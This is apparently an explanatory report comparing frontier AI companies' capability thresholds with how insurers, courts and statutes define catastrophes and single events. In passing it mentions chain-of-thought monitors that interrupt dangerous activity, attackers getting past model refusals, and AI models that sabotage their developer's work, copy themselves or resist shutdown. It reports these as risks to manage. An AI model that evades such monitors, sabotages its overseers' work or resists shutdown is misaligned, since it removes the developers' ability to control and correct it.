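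OpenAI can revise either document. It has committed to publishing material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Voluntary policies can also change quickly. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July.

If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, the Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards while leaving the definition of severe harm unchanged. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, so under that document OpenAI would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

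## How do companies use capability thresholds in place of counts of harm?

A company can test how many laboratory problems a model solves, but it can't test whether the model will cause thousands of deaths. The death toll would depend mostly on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, what materials they can get and how well hospitals cope.

Companies start with a harm and work backwards to the abilities that could lead to it. The method is clearest in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then use the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so as the threshold.

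### From a feared attack to a test

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons, for example, are meant to prevent an attack that kills a great many people. OpenAI divides the process of carrying out such an attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker must complete every stage, so help with the hardest one matters most.

Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages and a 2% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 800. If a model made one of the easier stages certain, that chance would double to 1 in 400. If it instead raised the chance at the hardest stage from 2% to 20%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 1 in 80.

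OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It uses "novices" to mean people with a basic technical background in the subject. For many beginners the obstacle is practical skill, such as working out why a procedure failed when they seemed to follow it correctly. An experienced colleague could explain the failure, and a capable model might too.

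Specialists write the tests, which cover all five stages and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. If the model scores above a level the company set beforehand, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can either conclude that the model has reached the threshold or order slower checks, such as laboratory studies and reviews by outside experts.

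A model that reaches the High threshold needs protection against theft while OpenAI is developing it, and strong safeguards against misuse before release. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for users who seem to be planning an attack, or give access only to people it trusts.

A model that answers written questions well may not be much use to a beginner in a laboratory. A poor score can understate a model's abilities, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The evidence for the chemical half of the threshold is weaker, because OpenAI prioritizes biology tests, since a biological attack could be worse than a chemical one, and also uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons.

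### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI builds thresholds and tests like these only for dangers that meet all five of its criteria.

- Plausible: staff can trace a causal path from the AI ability to the severe harm.
- Measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's figures for deaths, grave injuries or economic damage.
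- Net new: people couldn't already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little expertise using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a workable way to put it right.

A harm that was already possible can still count as "net new" if a model changes who can cause it and at what cost. An example is a cyberattack that 50 skilled criminals could have run in 2021 and that one unskilled person can now run with a model for $500.

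Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently pass all five tests. OpenAI doesn't yet have a tracked category for models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, because it considers its account of how that would lead to severe harm too immature. This risk is close to one of California's three pathways, a model evading control. OpenAI covers part of it by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) once a model reaches High in any tracked category.

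### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic lists its capability thresholds in a table in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was most recently revised in July 2026.

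| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or new one without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Fully automates AI research |
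| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold | No threshold at this level |
| Anthropic, more advanced abilities | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons | No threshold | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
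| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google team improving AI |

Google DeepMind's biology threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic has another threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage that company's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

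OpenAI and Anthropic define their biology thresholds mainly by who gets help and with what, while Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on the size of the harm. To decide whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", its staff have to estimate how many people might attack, how often they would succeed and how bad the results would be, but the company gives no figure for "severe". In April it added a lower level for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm", again without figures. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the company doesn't explain how to distinguish significant harm from severe harm. A capability threshold written this way has the same problems as a harm threshold and also lacks a number that outsiders could use to check it.

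Anthropic's benchmark for new weapons is an event with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. The company has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because its draft bill lists cyberattacks as one of three routes to a catastrophe.

The thresholds for AI research are the furthest from any count of deaths, because faster research doesn't hurt anyone directly. The companies worry that a model that speeds up research may soon lead to one that crosses the other thresholds, and that new abilities could appear faster than the companies can test and control them.

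Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI must halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters and security for the model's weights, for models that can help with known weapons. For more advanced abilities, it separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. It also recommends how strong security against theft should be at each of these levels.

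### Extra help compared with what?

Most of the weapons thresholds measure how much extra help a model gives, so the result depends on what testers compare the model with. If they compare it with everything already available, including last year's models, a dangerous ability can develop gradually without any one model seeming to add much. For example, a beginner might have a 1% chance of making a weapon with an ordinary search engine, and each of six successive models might add two percentage points. The beginner's chance would be 13% with the sixth model, even though each developer could truthfully report that its model added only two points.

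The companies address this by comparing each model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, though it gives no date for known weapons. Under any of these baselines, most or all of the increase would count against the sixth model in the example.

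A fixed baseline solves the problem of gradual change, but it gets harder to use every year. A proper experiment would give one group of beginners the model and another group 2021 tools. But by 2026 many volunteers have learned their subject with AI, and ordinary search engines give AI answers. Laboratory equipment may also have become cheaper and easier to use, so today's beginners might do better than those of 2021 even without AI. A company that overlooked this would credit the improvement to the model, though that mistake would at least make it too cautious.

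For AI research, the choice of baseline alone can determine whether a threshold is met. Anthropic tests whether progress has doubled compared with both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

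In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies if progress would otherwise have slowed. If the rate would have halved without AI, but AI research assistants keep it steady, then AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without those assistants. Anthropic would still not treat the threshold as reached, because progress is no faster than it was in the past. It reasons that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. This choice is defensible, but a company could automate a large share of its research before crossing the threshold. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

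### When tests can't rule a danger out

OpenAI had incomplete evidence when it assessed the cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model. The company had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

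OpenAI tightened security without waiting for a firmer answer. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, better protected its weights, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra is used as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a response that interrupts dangerous activity. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

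On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). A perfect score is strong evidence of ability, but the benchmark can't measure ability beyond its hardest questions.

The sequence is a good argument for applying stronger controls before a company is sure a model needs them. If OpenAI had waited for a firm conclusion, it would have kept weaker controls for more than three weeks on a model that turned out to need the stronger ones. Anthropic had taken a similar approach to biological risks in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

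OpenAI released Astra on September 3 even though it had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The new safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and limiting access to its most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security weaknesses. Such precautions therefore cost money and also reduce safety in one respect, because defenders lose some of the help that attackers might have misused.

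It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. In August it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. If those requirements amounted to an adequate standard for Critical models, the company didn't need to stop all work on Astra. OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided whether it was adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had already objected that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities or committed to any particular level of assurance.

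Anthropic faced similar uncertainty with Claude Opus 4.6 but reached a different conclusion. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic thus did much of what its policy at the time would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, when it would have had to make a detailed case about such risks.

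Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research work. It has a separate threshold for sabotage risk, which depends partly on how heavily a company relies on its models and what they can access. This may well identify the danger better, since a model can do damage without being a competent researcher. But Anthropic also dropped the old threshold at about the time it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached it.

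Google reached a more definite conclusion about its own research. It restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September 2026 because of safety concerns (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Unlike a biology laboratory, Google can look at its own progress for evidence. Google DeepMind's policy explicitly allows this, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

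None of the three policies specifies how sure the company must be that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose two companies each think there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed one. The first could treat the threshold as reached because it can't rule that out, while the second could announce that the model probably falls short. Both would be describing the same evidence honestly, but only the first would have to add safeguards.

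### If a rival releases a similar model

All three companies use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so rivals' current models don't affect that decision. The companies can consider rivals' current models later, when they decide which safeguards the model needs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival's model can affect | The safeguards OpenAI requires | The decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and how much security the model needs |
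| Must the company disclose that it relied on this? | Yes | Yes, in a published risk report | Not as a condition |
| Must its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's? | Yes | Only in some situations, and matching them is enough | Not as a condition |
| Who approves | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and safety officer, plus the board and a trust that helps oversee the company if the comparison plays a major role | An internal governance body |

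The companies argue in their defence that one careful developer can't make the world safe alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 version replaced that commitment with the separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations.

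The defence is strongest where attackers can easily switch between models. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attackers and a rival's stop only 20. If every attacker tries both models, at least 80 succeed with the rival's, so the first company's stricter safeguards add little safety. But some attackers will know only one product. If 100 attackers try only the first company's model, loosening its safeguards to stop 90 instead of 99 lets ten succeed instead of one. OpenAI may make such a change only if it judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. To judge that, it has to estimate how attackers choose between products, and nobody has good data on this.

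Under these clauses, one company can also relax its safeguards because of a rival, and a third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this down, and its duty to announce the change gives critics a chance to object. Google DeepMind has neither rule. It can cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk, and can accept weaker security against theft if other public models with similar abilities are less protected. It argues that strict security does society little good unless the whole field adopts it.

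Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its rivals. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will match them or delay. In the most likely situation, several companies are close together and some are less careful than others. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case, though it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

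Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost and effort. It does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

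## How do insurers and reinsurers define a catastrophe?

Insurers define a catastrophe financially, as an event that leads many policyholders to claim at once. A hailstorm that injures nobody can be a catastrophe if it damages 30,000 insured cars, while an earthquake that kills thousands of people may cost insurers little if few of the victims had insurance. Insurers still disagree about what counts as one event, even though they mostly argue about disasters that have already happened and claims they have already received.

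### How a contract turns claims into an event

Catastrophe reinsurance usually pays per event. To find out what its reinsurer owes, an insurer goes through four steps.

1. It groups the claims that arise from one event into a "loss occurrence". One American wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* covers losses from one event within a state and the states next to it.
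2. It applies the hours clause, which limits the occurrence to losses within a set period.
3. It subtracts the attachment point.
4. It claims the rest from the reinsurer, up to the limit of the cover.

An hours clause usually sets a period of 72, 96 or 168 hours, or up to 504 hours (21 days) for some kinds of disaster, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Another contract on Law Insider allows 72 hours for wind and hail and 168 hours for most other perils.

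The contract may let the insurer choose when the period starts. Suppose a windstorm lasts five days and costs an insurer $30 million, $60 million, $80 million, $50 million and $20 million on successive days. With a 72-hour clause and an attachment point of $100 million, the insurer would start the period on the second day. The loss occurrence would then total $190 million, and the reinsurer would pay $90 million. If the period had to start on the first day, the occurrence would total $170 million and the reinsurer would pay $70 million. Some contracts also let the insurer divide a long disaster into two or more occurrences, as long as the periods don't overlap and no loss is counted twice.

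The number of events can matter more than the size of the loss. In the table below, the reinsurer covers up to $200 million of losses above an attachment point of $100 million, and the full cover is available again for each new event.

| Total loss | How the parties count it | Insurer bears | Reinsurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $270 million | One event | $100 million | $170 million |
| $270 million | Three events of $90 million | $270 million | Nothing |
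| $900 million | One event | $700 million | $200 million |
| $900 million | Three events of $300 million | $300 million | $600 million |

The insurer wants the smaller loss to count as one event, because none of the three events would reach the attachment point alone. It wants the larger loss to count as three, because a single event would use up the limit. Neither side always benefits from a broad or narrow definition of "event", so the same lawyer may well argue for one this year and the other next year.

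### Two fires in Los Angeles

American insurers often rely on Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk, to define a catastrophe. PCS gives an event a catastrophe serial number when it believes that insured property losses are likely to exceed $25 million and that the event will affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. It sets no figure for "significant". PCS was already using the $25 million threshold in 2005 (Insurance Journal, 2005). Prices have risen by more than half since then, so events that cause less damage now qualify.

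Contracts can refer to a PCS serial number, although the number alone doesn't oblige anyone to pay. In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed much of two communities in the Los Angeles area, and the insurer Mercury General (2025) had to decide whether to count them as one catastrophe or two. Its reinsurance contract allowed it to combine events within a 150-mile radius into one. The contract also allowed it to treat events separately if PCS had classified each as its own catastrophe, as PCS had done with these fires.

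Mercury's reinsurance had an attachment point of $150 million per event, with $1.29 billion of cover above it. If Mercury counted the fires as two events, it would bear the first $150 million of each, plus 8% of the part of the second loss between $650 million and $1.3 billion. It might also recover money from whoever was responsible for the Eaton fire. Suppose the fires cost $1.8 billion, the middle of Mercury's estimate at the time, and 55% of that came from Palisades. Excluding some small items and the extra premium for restoring the cover, Mercury would bear the following amounts.

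| | Counted as one event | Counted as two events |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury recovers nothing for Eaton | $510 million | $313 million |
| Mercury recovers half of the Eaton loss | $150 million | $300 million |

Counting two events would cost Mercury less in the first case, and counting one would cost it less in the second. Under either count, Mercury could owe up to $101 million in extra premium. Carrier Management (2025) calculated a total of $401 million for two events, which is the sum of the two attachment points and that premium.

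*Mercury 'less likely' to classify Palisades and Eaton as two events* (Song, 2025) reported that Mercury's chief executive described two events as "less likely" in February because the company expected to recover 40% to 70% of its Eaton losses. Mercury General's *2025 Annual Report* later put the expected total loss from the fires higher, at about $2.2 billion. If the split between the fires stayed the same and Mercury recovered half of its Eaton loss, it would bear $415 million for one event and $300 million for two, so two events would again leave it with the smaller loss.

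Both fires were far above PCS's $25 million threshold, so the threshold did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended on PCS's decision to issue two serial numbers and on a contract that gave Mercury the choice. Verisk's *Southern California Fires* noted that other insurers might do the same, and that the definition of the event could noticeably change how the total loss was split between insurers and reinsurers.

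### What courts mean by one event

If the contract doesn't give one side the choice, the dispute may go to arbitrators or a court. In *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026), an English Commercial Court case, an insurer had paid 174 claims for conferences, sports fixtures and similar gatherings cancelled during the Covid pandemic. Its reinsurance covered losses "arising out of one event", with a deductible of $1 million.

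WRBC, the insurer, argued that the government restrictions in each of seven places (six American states and England) counted as one event. That produced seven large groups of losses and a claim of about $177 million. The reinsurers argued that each cancelled conference was an event. On that reading, only 40 of the 174 losses exceeded $1 million, and the reinsurers would have owed about $40 million. Their argument was respectable because the contract elsewhere defined "Any One Event" as any one conference or exhibition.

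The judge nevertheless ruled for WRBC. He decided that an "event" in the clause about limits meant whatever had caused the losses. He then had to decide which restriction, if any, had caused each of the 174 cancellations, and he allowed the vast majority of the claims.

English courts distinguish an event from a cause. Lord Mustill said in a 1996 case that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. A contract that groups losses by "originating cause" therefore combines more of them than one that groups them by "event". Judges decide whether losses came from one event by considering how closely they share a cause, a place and a time, and what the people responsible intended. Judges treat these factors as aids to judgement, and two cases with similar facts can be decided differently.

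A court treated six months of official travel warnings after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as one occurrence because they repeated the same message about the same attacks. In a pandemic case, another judge found that the British government's advice on March 16, 2020, to avoid pubs and its order four days later to close them were separate occurrences. The pub company in that case, Stonegate, had 760 pubs. Its insurers wanted everything treated as a single occurrence, which would have capped their payment at £2.5 million.

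Some contracts use the word "catastrophe" itself. Covéa, which insured British nurseries, paid about £69.3 million in claims after the government closed them in March 2020. It could recover from its reinsurer only if more than £10 million of those losses came from "one catastrophe". The law firm Keoghs points out that the contract didn't define the term. The reinsurer argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent, like a storm. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024 and upheld an award in Covéa's favour.

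The contract also covered only losses that occurred within a 168-hour period, though Covéa could choose when the period began. A nursery that stayed shut for three months lost most of its income after the first week. The court accepted that each nursery's loss occurred when it had to close, so the income lost later counted too. On a stricter reading, Covéa could have claimed very little, even though the catastrophe itself was accepted.

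Under California's law on frontier models, it matters whether harm came from "a single incident", but the law has no hours clause, no rule about distance and no list of what makes two harms part of the same incident. Insurers' contracts often have all of these, yet judges still spend weeks deciding whether harms count as one event.

### When a cyberattack becomes an act of war

Insurers generally exclude war because it can cause more damage than all of them together could pay for. Cyberattacks by governments are harder to classify. Turk (2024) explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, was concerned that a government trying to disrupt another country might design an attack to make many systems fail together. Since March 31, 2023, cyber policies sold through Lloyd's have had to include an exclusion for such attacks.

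The most common version that year was LMA5567A/B, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd’s Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). The text of the "A" form, which dates from January 2023, is in the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025). Outside a war or the immediate preparation for one, an insurer must show two things before it can refuse a claim:

- The attack was a "cyber operation", meaning that a state carried it out, directed it or controlled it.
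- The attack made some country an "impacted state", by having a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking, health care or power.

Even then, the insurer still pays for affected computers outside the impacted state.

Suppose a government's hackers disable most of one country's hospitals and banks for a week, and the same malware stops a car factory there and another across the border, where essential services keep running. The insurer can refuse to pay for the first factory but must pay for the second. If a criminal gang with no government backing had done the same damage, the exclusion would not apply to either factory.

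The clause doesn't give a figure for "major", so a policyholder has a reason to argue that the national disaster was milder than it looked, and the insurer has a reason to argue that it was worse. Illinois SB 3444 would create the same incentives around its 100-casualty threshold.

Deciding who carried out an attack is at least as hard as measuring its effects. The original clause of November 2021, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the computers were located had blamed another state. The insurer could withhold payment while waiting for that government to decide. A government may stay silent for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with whether the claim is valid. Under the 2023 version, both sides are to consider whatever reasonable evidence is available, including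 official blame. The "B" form has no rule on attribution, so insurers that use it must explain to Lloyd's how they will decide who was responsible.

Insurers have also adjusted the definition of an impacted state. Under several AIG wordings in the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), an attack that hits only the policyholder doesn't trigger this part of the exclusion, however badly it harms the country. This change would be very valuable to a company that processes most of a nation's card payments.

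Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* says that many policies outside Lloyd's still have war exclusions close to wording that predates the Second World War. Older wording of this type can be broad. In a 2026 case about the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines, summarised in CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (2026), the insurers avoided a €580 million claim because the damage was at least indirectly a consequence of the war in Ukraine. The court didn't need to decide who had set the explosives. An insurer relying on the "impacted state" part of the 2023 cyber clause couldn't avoid that question, because the clause applies only if a state was behind the attack.

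### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Insurers also pass on cyber losses by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn interest on it. If a qualifying event happens, the insurer uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

Most of the early cyber bonds define the event that triggers payment by the insurer's own claims. The first full bond from Beazley, a London-based insurer, would start to pay once a cyber event cost Beazley $500 million, according to the trade publication Artemis. Beazley's fourth, a $300 million bond issued in December 2025, also pays based on losses from a single cyber event, but starts at $1 billion. Chubb's 2026 bond covers "widespread cyber loss events" and sets separate loss thresholds for North America and the rest of the world, plus an overall threshold.

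Payment on Swiss Re's 2023 bond depends instead on losses across the whole industry, as estimated by PERILS, an independent data company (Geneva Association, 2024). Investors may prefer this because the insurer can't influence the payment by settling claims generously. But the insurer risks collecting nothing if an event hits its own customers hard and costs the rest of the industry little. PCS also estimates industry losses from cyberattacks, and its threshold for a cyber catastrophe is $250 million in insured losses, ten times its threshold for American property.

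A storm is fairly easy to recognise as one event because it has a path and a date. Suppose instead that 20 criminal gangs find the same flaw in a popular program, and over three months each uses it to cause $40 million of claims at the same insurer. If the flaw is the event, the loss is $800 million, and a bond that covers losses above $500 million pays $300 million. If each gang's campaign is a separate event, the bond pays nothing. Under Lord Mustill's distinction between events and causes, the flaw looks more like a cause, so the payout would depend on the bond's exact wording.

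### When an official certifies terrorism

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to stop covering terrorism. The act requires insurers to offer that cover to businesses and promises federal help with very large losses. The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, then certify that an "act of terrorism" has taken place, before the federal help becomes available.

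The act must be violent or dangerous, must cause damage in the United States (or to certain American aircraft, ships or missions abroad), and must be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. The Secretary can't certify it unless insured losses exceed $5 million. PCS adopted the same $5 million threshold in 2005 for its own records of terrorist events in the United States.

A separate figure, the program trigger, determines when the government starts to pay. Since 2020 it has been $200 million in insured losses across the industry from certified acts in a calendar year. An attack that cost insurers $150 million could therefore be certified as terrorism without the government paying anything. Because the trigger is based on the year's total, applying it doesn't require deciding whether three bombings in one week were one event or three.

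Once losses pass the trigger, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest, within an annual ceiling of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $500 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $300 million, or $260 million in all. The government would pay the other $240 million.

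Certification can affect a claim even when the federal government pays nothing. A business can decline terrorism cover to lower its premium, and its policy may then exclude certified acts. If the Secretary certifies an attack, that business may lose a claim it could otherwise have made.

Courts cannot review the Secretary's decision to certify or not. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, although President Obama had called it an act of terror. An official with this power can quickly settle the kind of question that took the English courts years in the Covid cases, but delaying for political reasons can affect thousands of private contracts. Anyone designing a similar backstop for AI would have to decide who certifies the disaster as well as how large it must be. The 2019 renewal of the terrorism act runs until December 31, 2027.

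### Five people in hospital

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, and Congress extended it in 2024 to the end of 2065. Plant operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident at any one plant exceed that plant's insurance. The act also has a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which makes it easier for victims to win compensation.

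The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides whether an accident at a commercial plant belongs in this category, applies two tests. The first is whether a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material left the site. A whole-body dose of more than 20 rem to someone outside the plant would be enough, which is roughly 60 times what an average American gets from natural sources in a year. The second is whether the accident caused substantial damage off the site, and any one of these findings is enough:

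- Five or more people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffered at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffered at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffered $5,000 or more in damage, and the total was at least $1 million.

The dollar tests also count damage that will probably occur later, so the commission doesn't have to wait for every bill.

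In an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the plant's operator can't defend itself by arguing that it took reasonable care or that a victim was partly to blame. It also gives up some defences based on legal immunity and on how long the victim took to sue. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries and show how much they lost. By contrast, Illinois SB 3444 would use its casualty threshold to shield developers from negligence claims.

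Price-Anderson's casualty threshold is far lower than the one in the state AI laws, partly because it applies after an accident, to people who are already hurt. Setting it too high would make some victims' lawsuits harder to win.

A low damage threshold doesn't guarantee that victims benefit. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the commission took about a year to decide that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had left the site. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including compensation for families who had evacuated. That is many times the $5 million in the damage test, but an accident must also pass the radiation test. The act makes the commission's finding final, so no court could reconsider it, and people who sued over the accident had to do so without those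 waivers.

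## How do insurance contracts treat large losses caused by AI?

Insurers that exclude AI from their contracts define the exclusion by the technology involved, regardless of the size of the loss, so the same exclusion can apply to a $40,000 claim and a $400 million one. Insurers that expressly cover AI use dollar figures only to limit what they will pay. For most businesses, the highest limit is about $50 million.

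### Exclusions written around a technology

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers across the United States use. Since January 2026 it has offered three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to liability policies, which pay when a business has injured someone or damaged their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

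| Form | Type of cover it changes | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so a business whose policy has only the CG 40 48 exclusion would lose cover for claims that its chatbot defamed a rival, but not for claims that the chatbot's advice injured a customer.

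The key phrase in all three forms is "arising out of". PropertyCasualty360's *General liability endorsements* (2025) shows it in CG 40 47, and it also appears in CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, which the Insurance Services Office published separately, each under the title *Exclusion* (2025). These last two forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model", trained on data, that can create "content or responses". The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples.

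Suppose a company's website tells customers to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. If an employee wrote the instructions, the company's insurer would normally pay the injured customers, up to the policy's limit, whether there were one or 300. If a chatbot wrote them and the policy included CG 40 47, the insurer would pay nothing, however many customers were injured.

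Some insurers have written broader exclusions, often called "absolute". One from W.R. Berkley removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service "incorporating" it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The law firm Haynes Boone found a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

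Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports that absolute exclusions are appearing in policies that cover claims against a company's directors and claims by its employees. These exclusions can remove cover for losses unrelated to physical harm. For example, shareholders might sue a company for exaggerating what its AI could do. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that a directors' policy may cover such a claim, but an absolute exclusion could remove that cover.

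In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted 39 threats as excluded by one of Berkley's absolute exclusions, but only three as excluded by the ISO forms. Part of that gap comes from their cautious rule for counting threats under the ISO wording. They say the wording could exclude many more threats if courts read it broadly.

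More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, CSIS reports. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among those that filed. Filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own, so the number of filings doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

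### When both sides argue about what counts as AI

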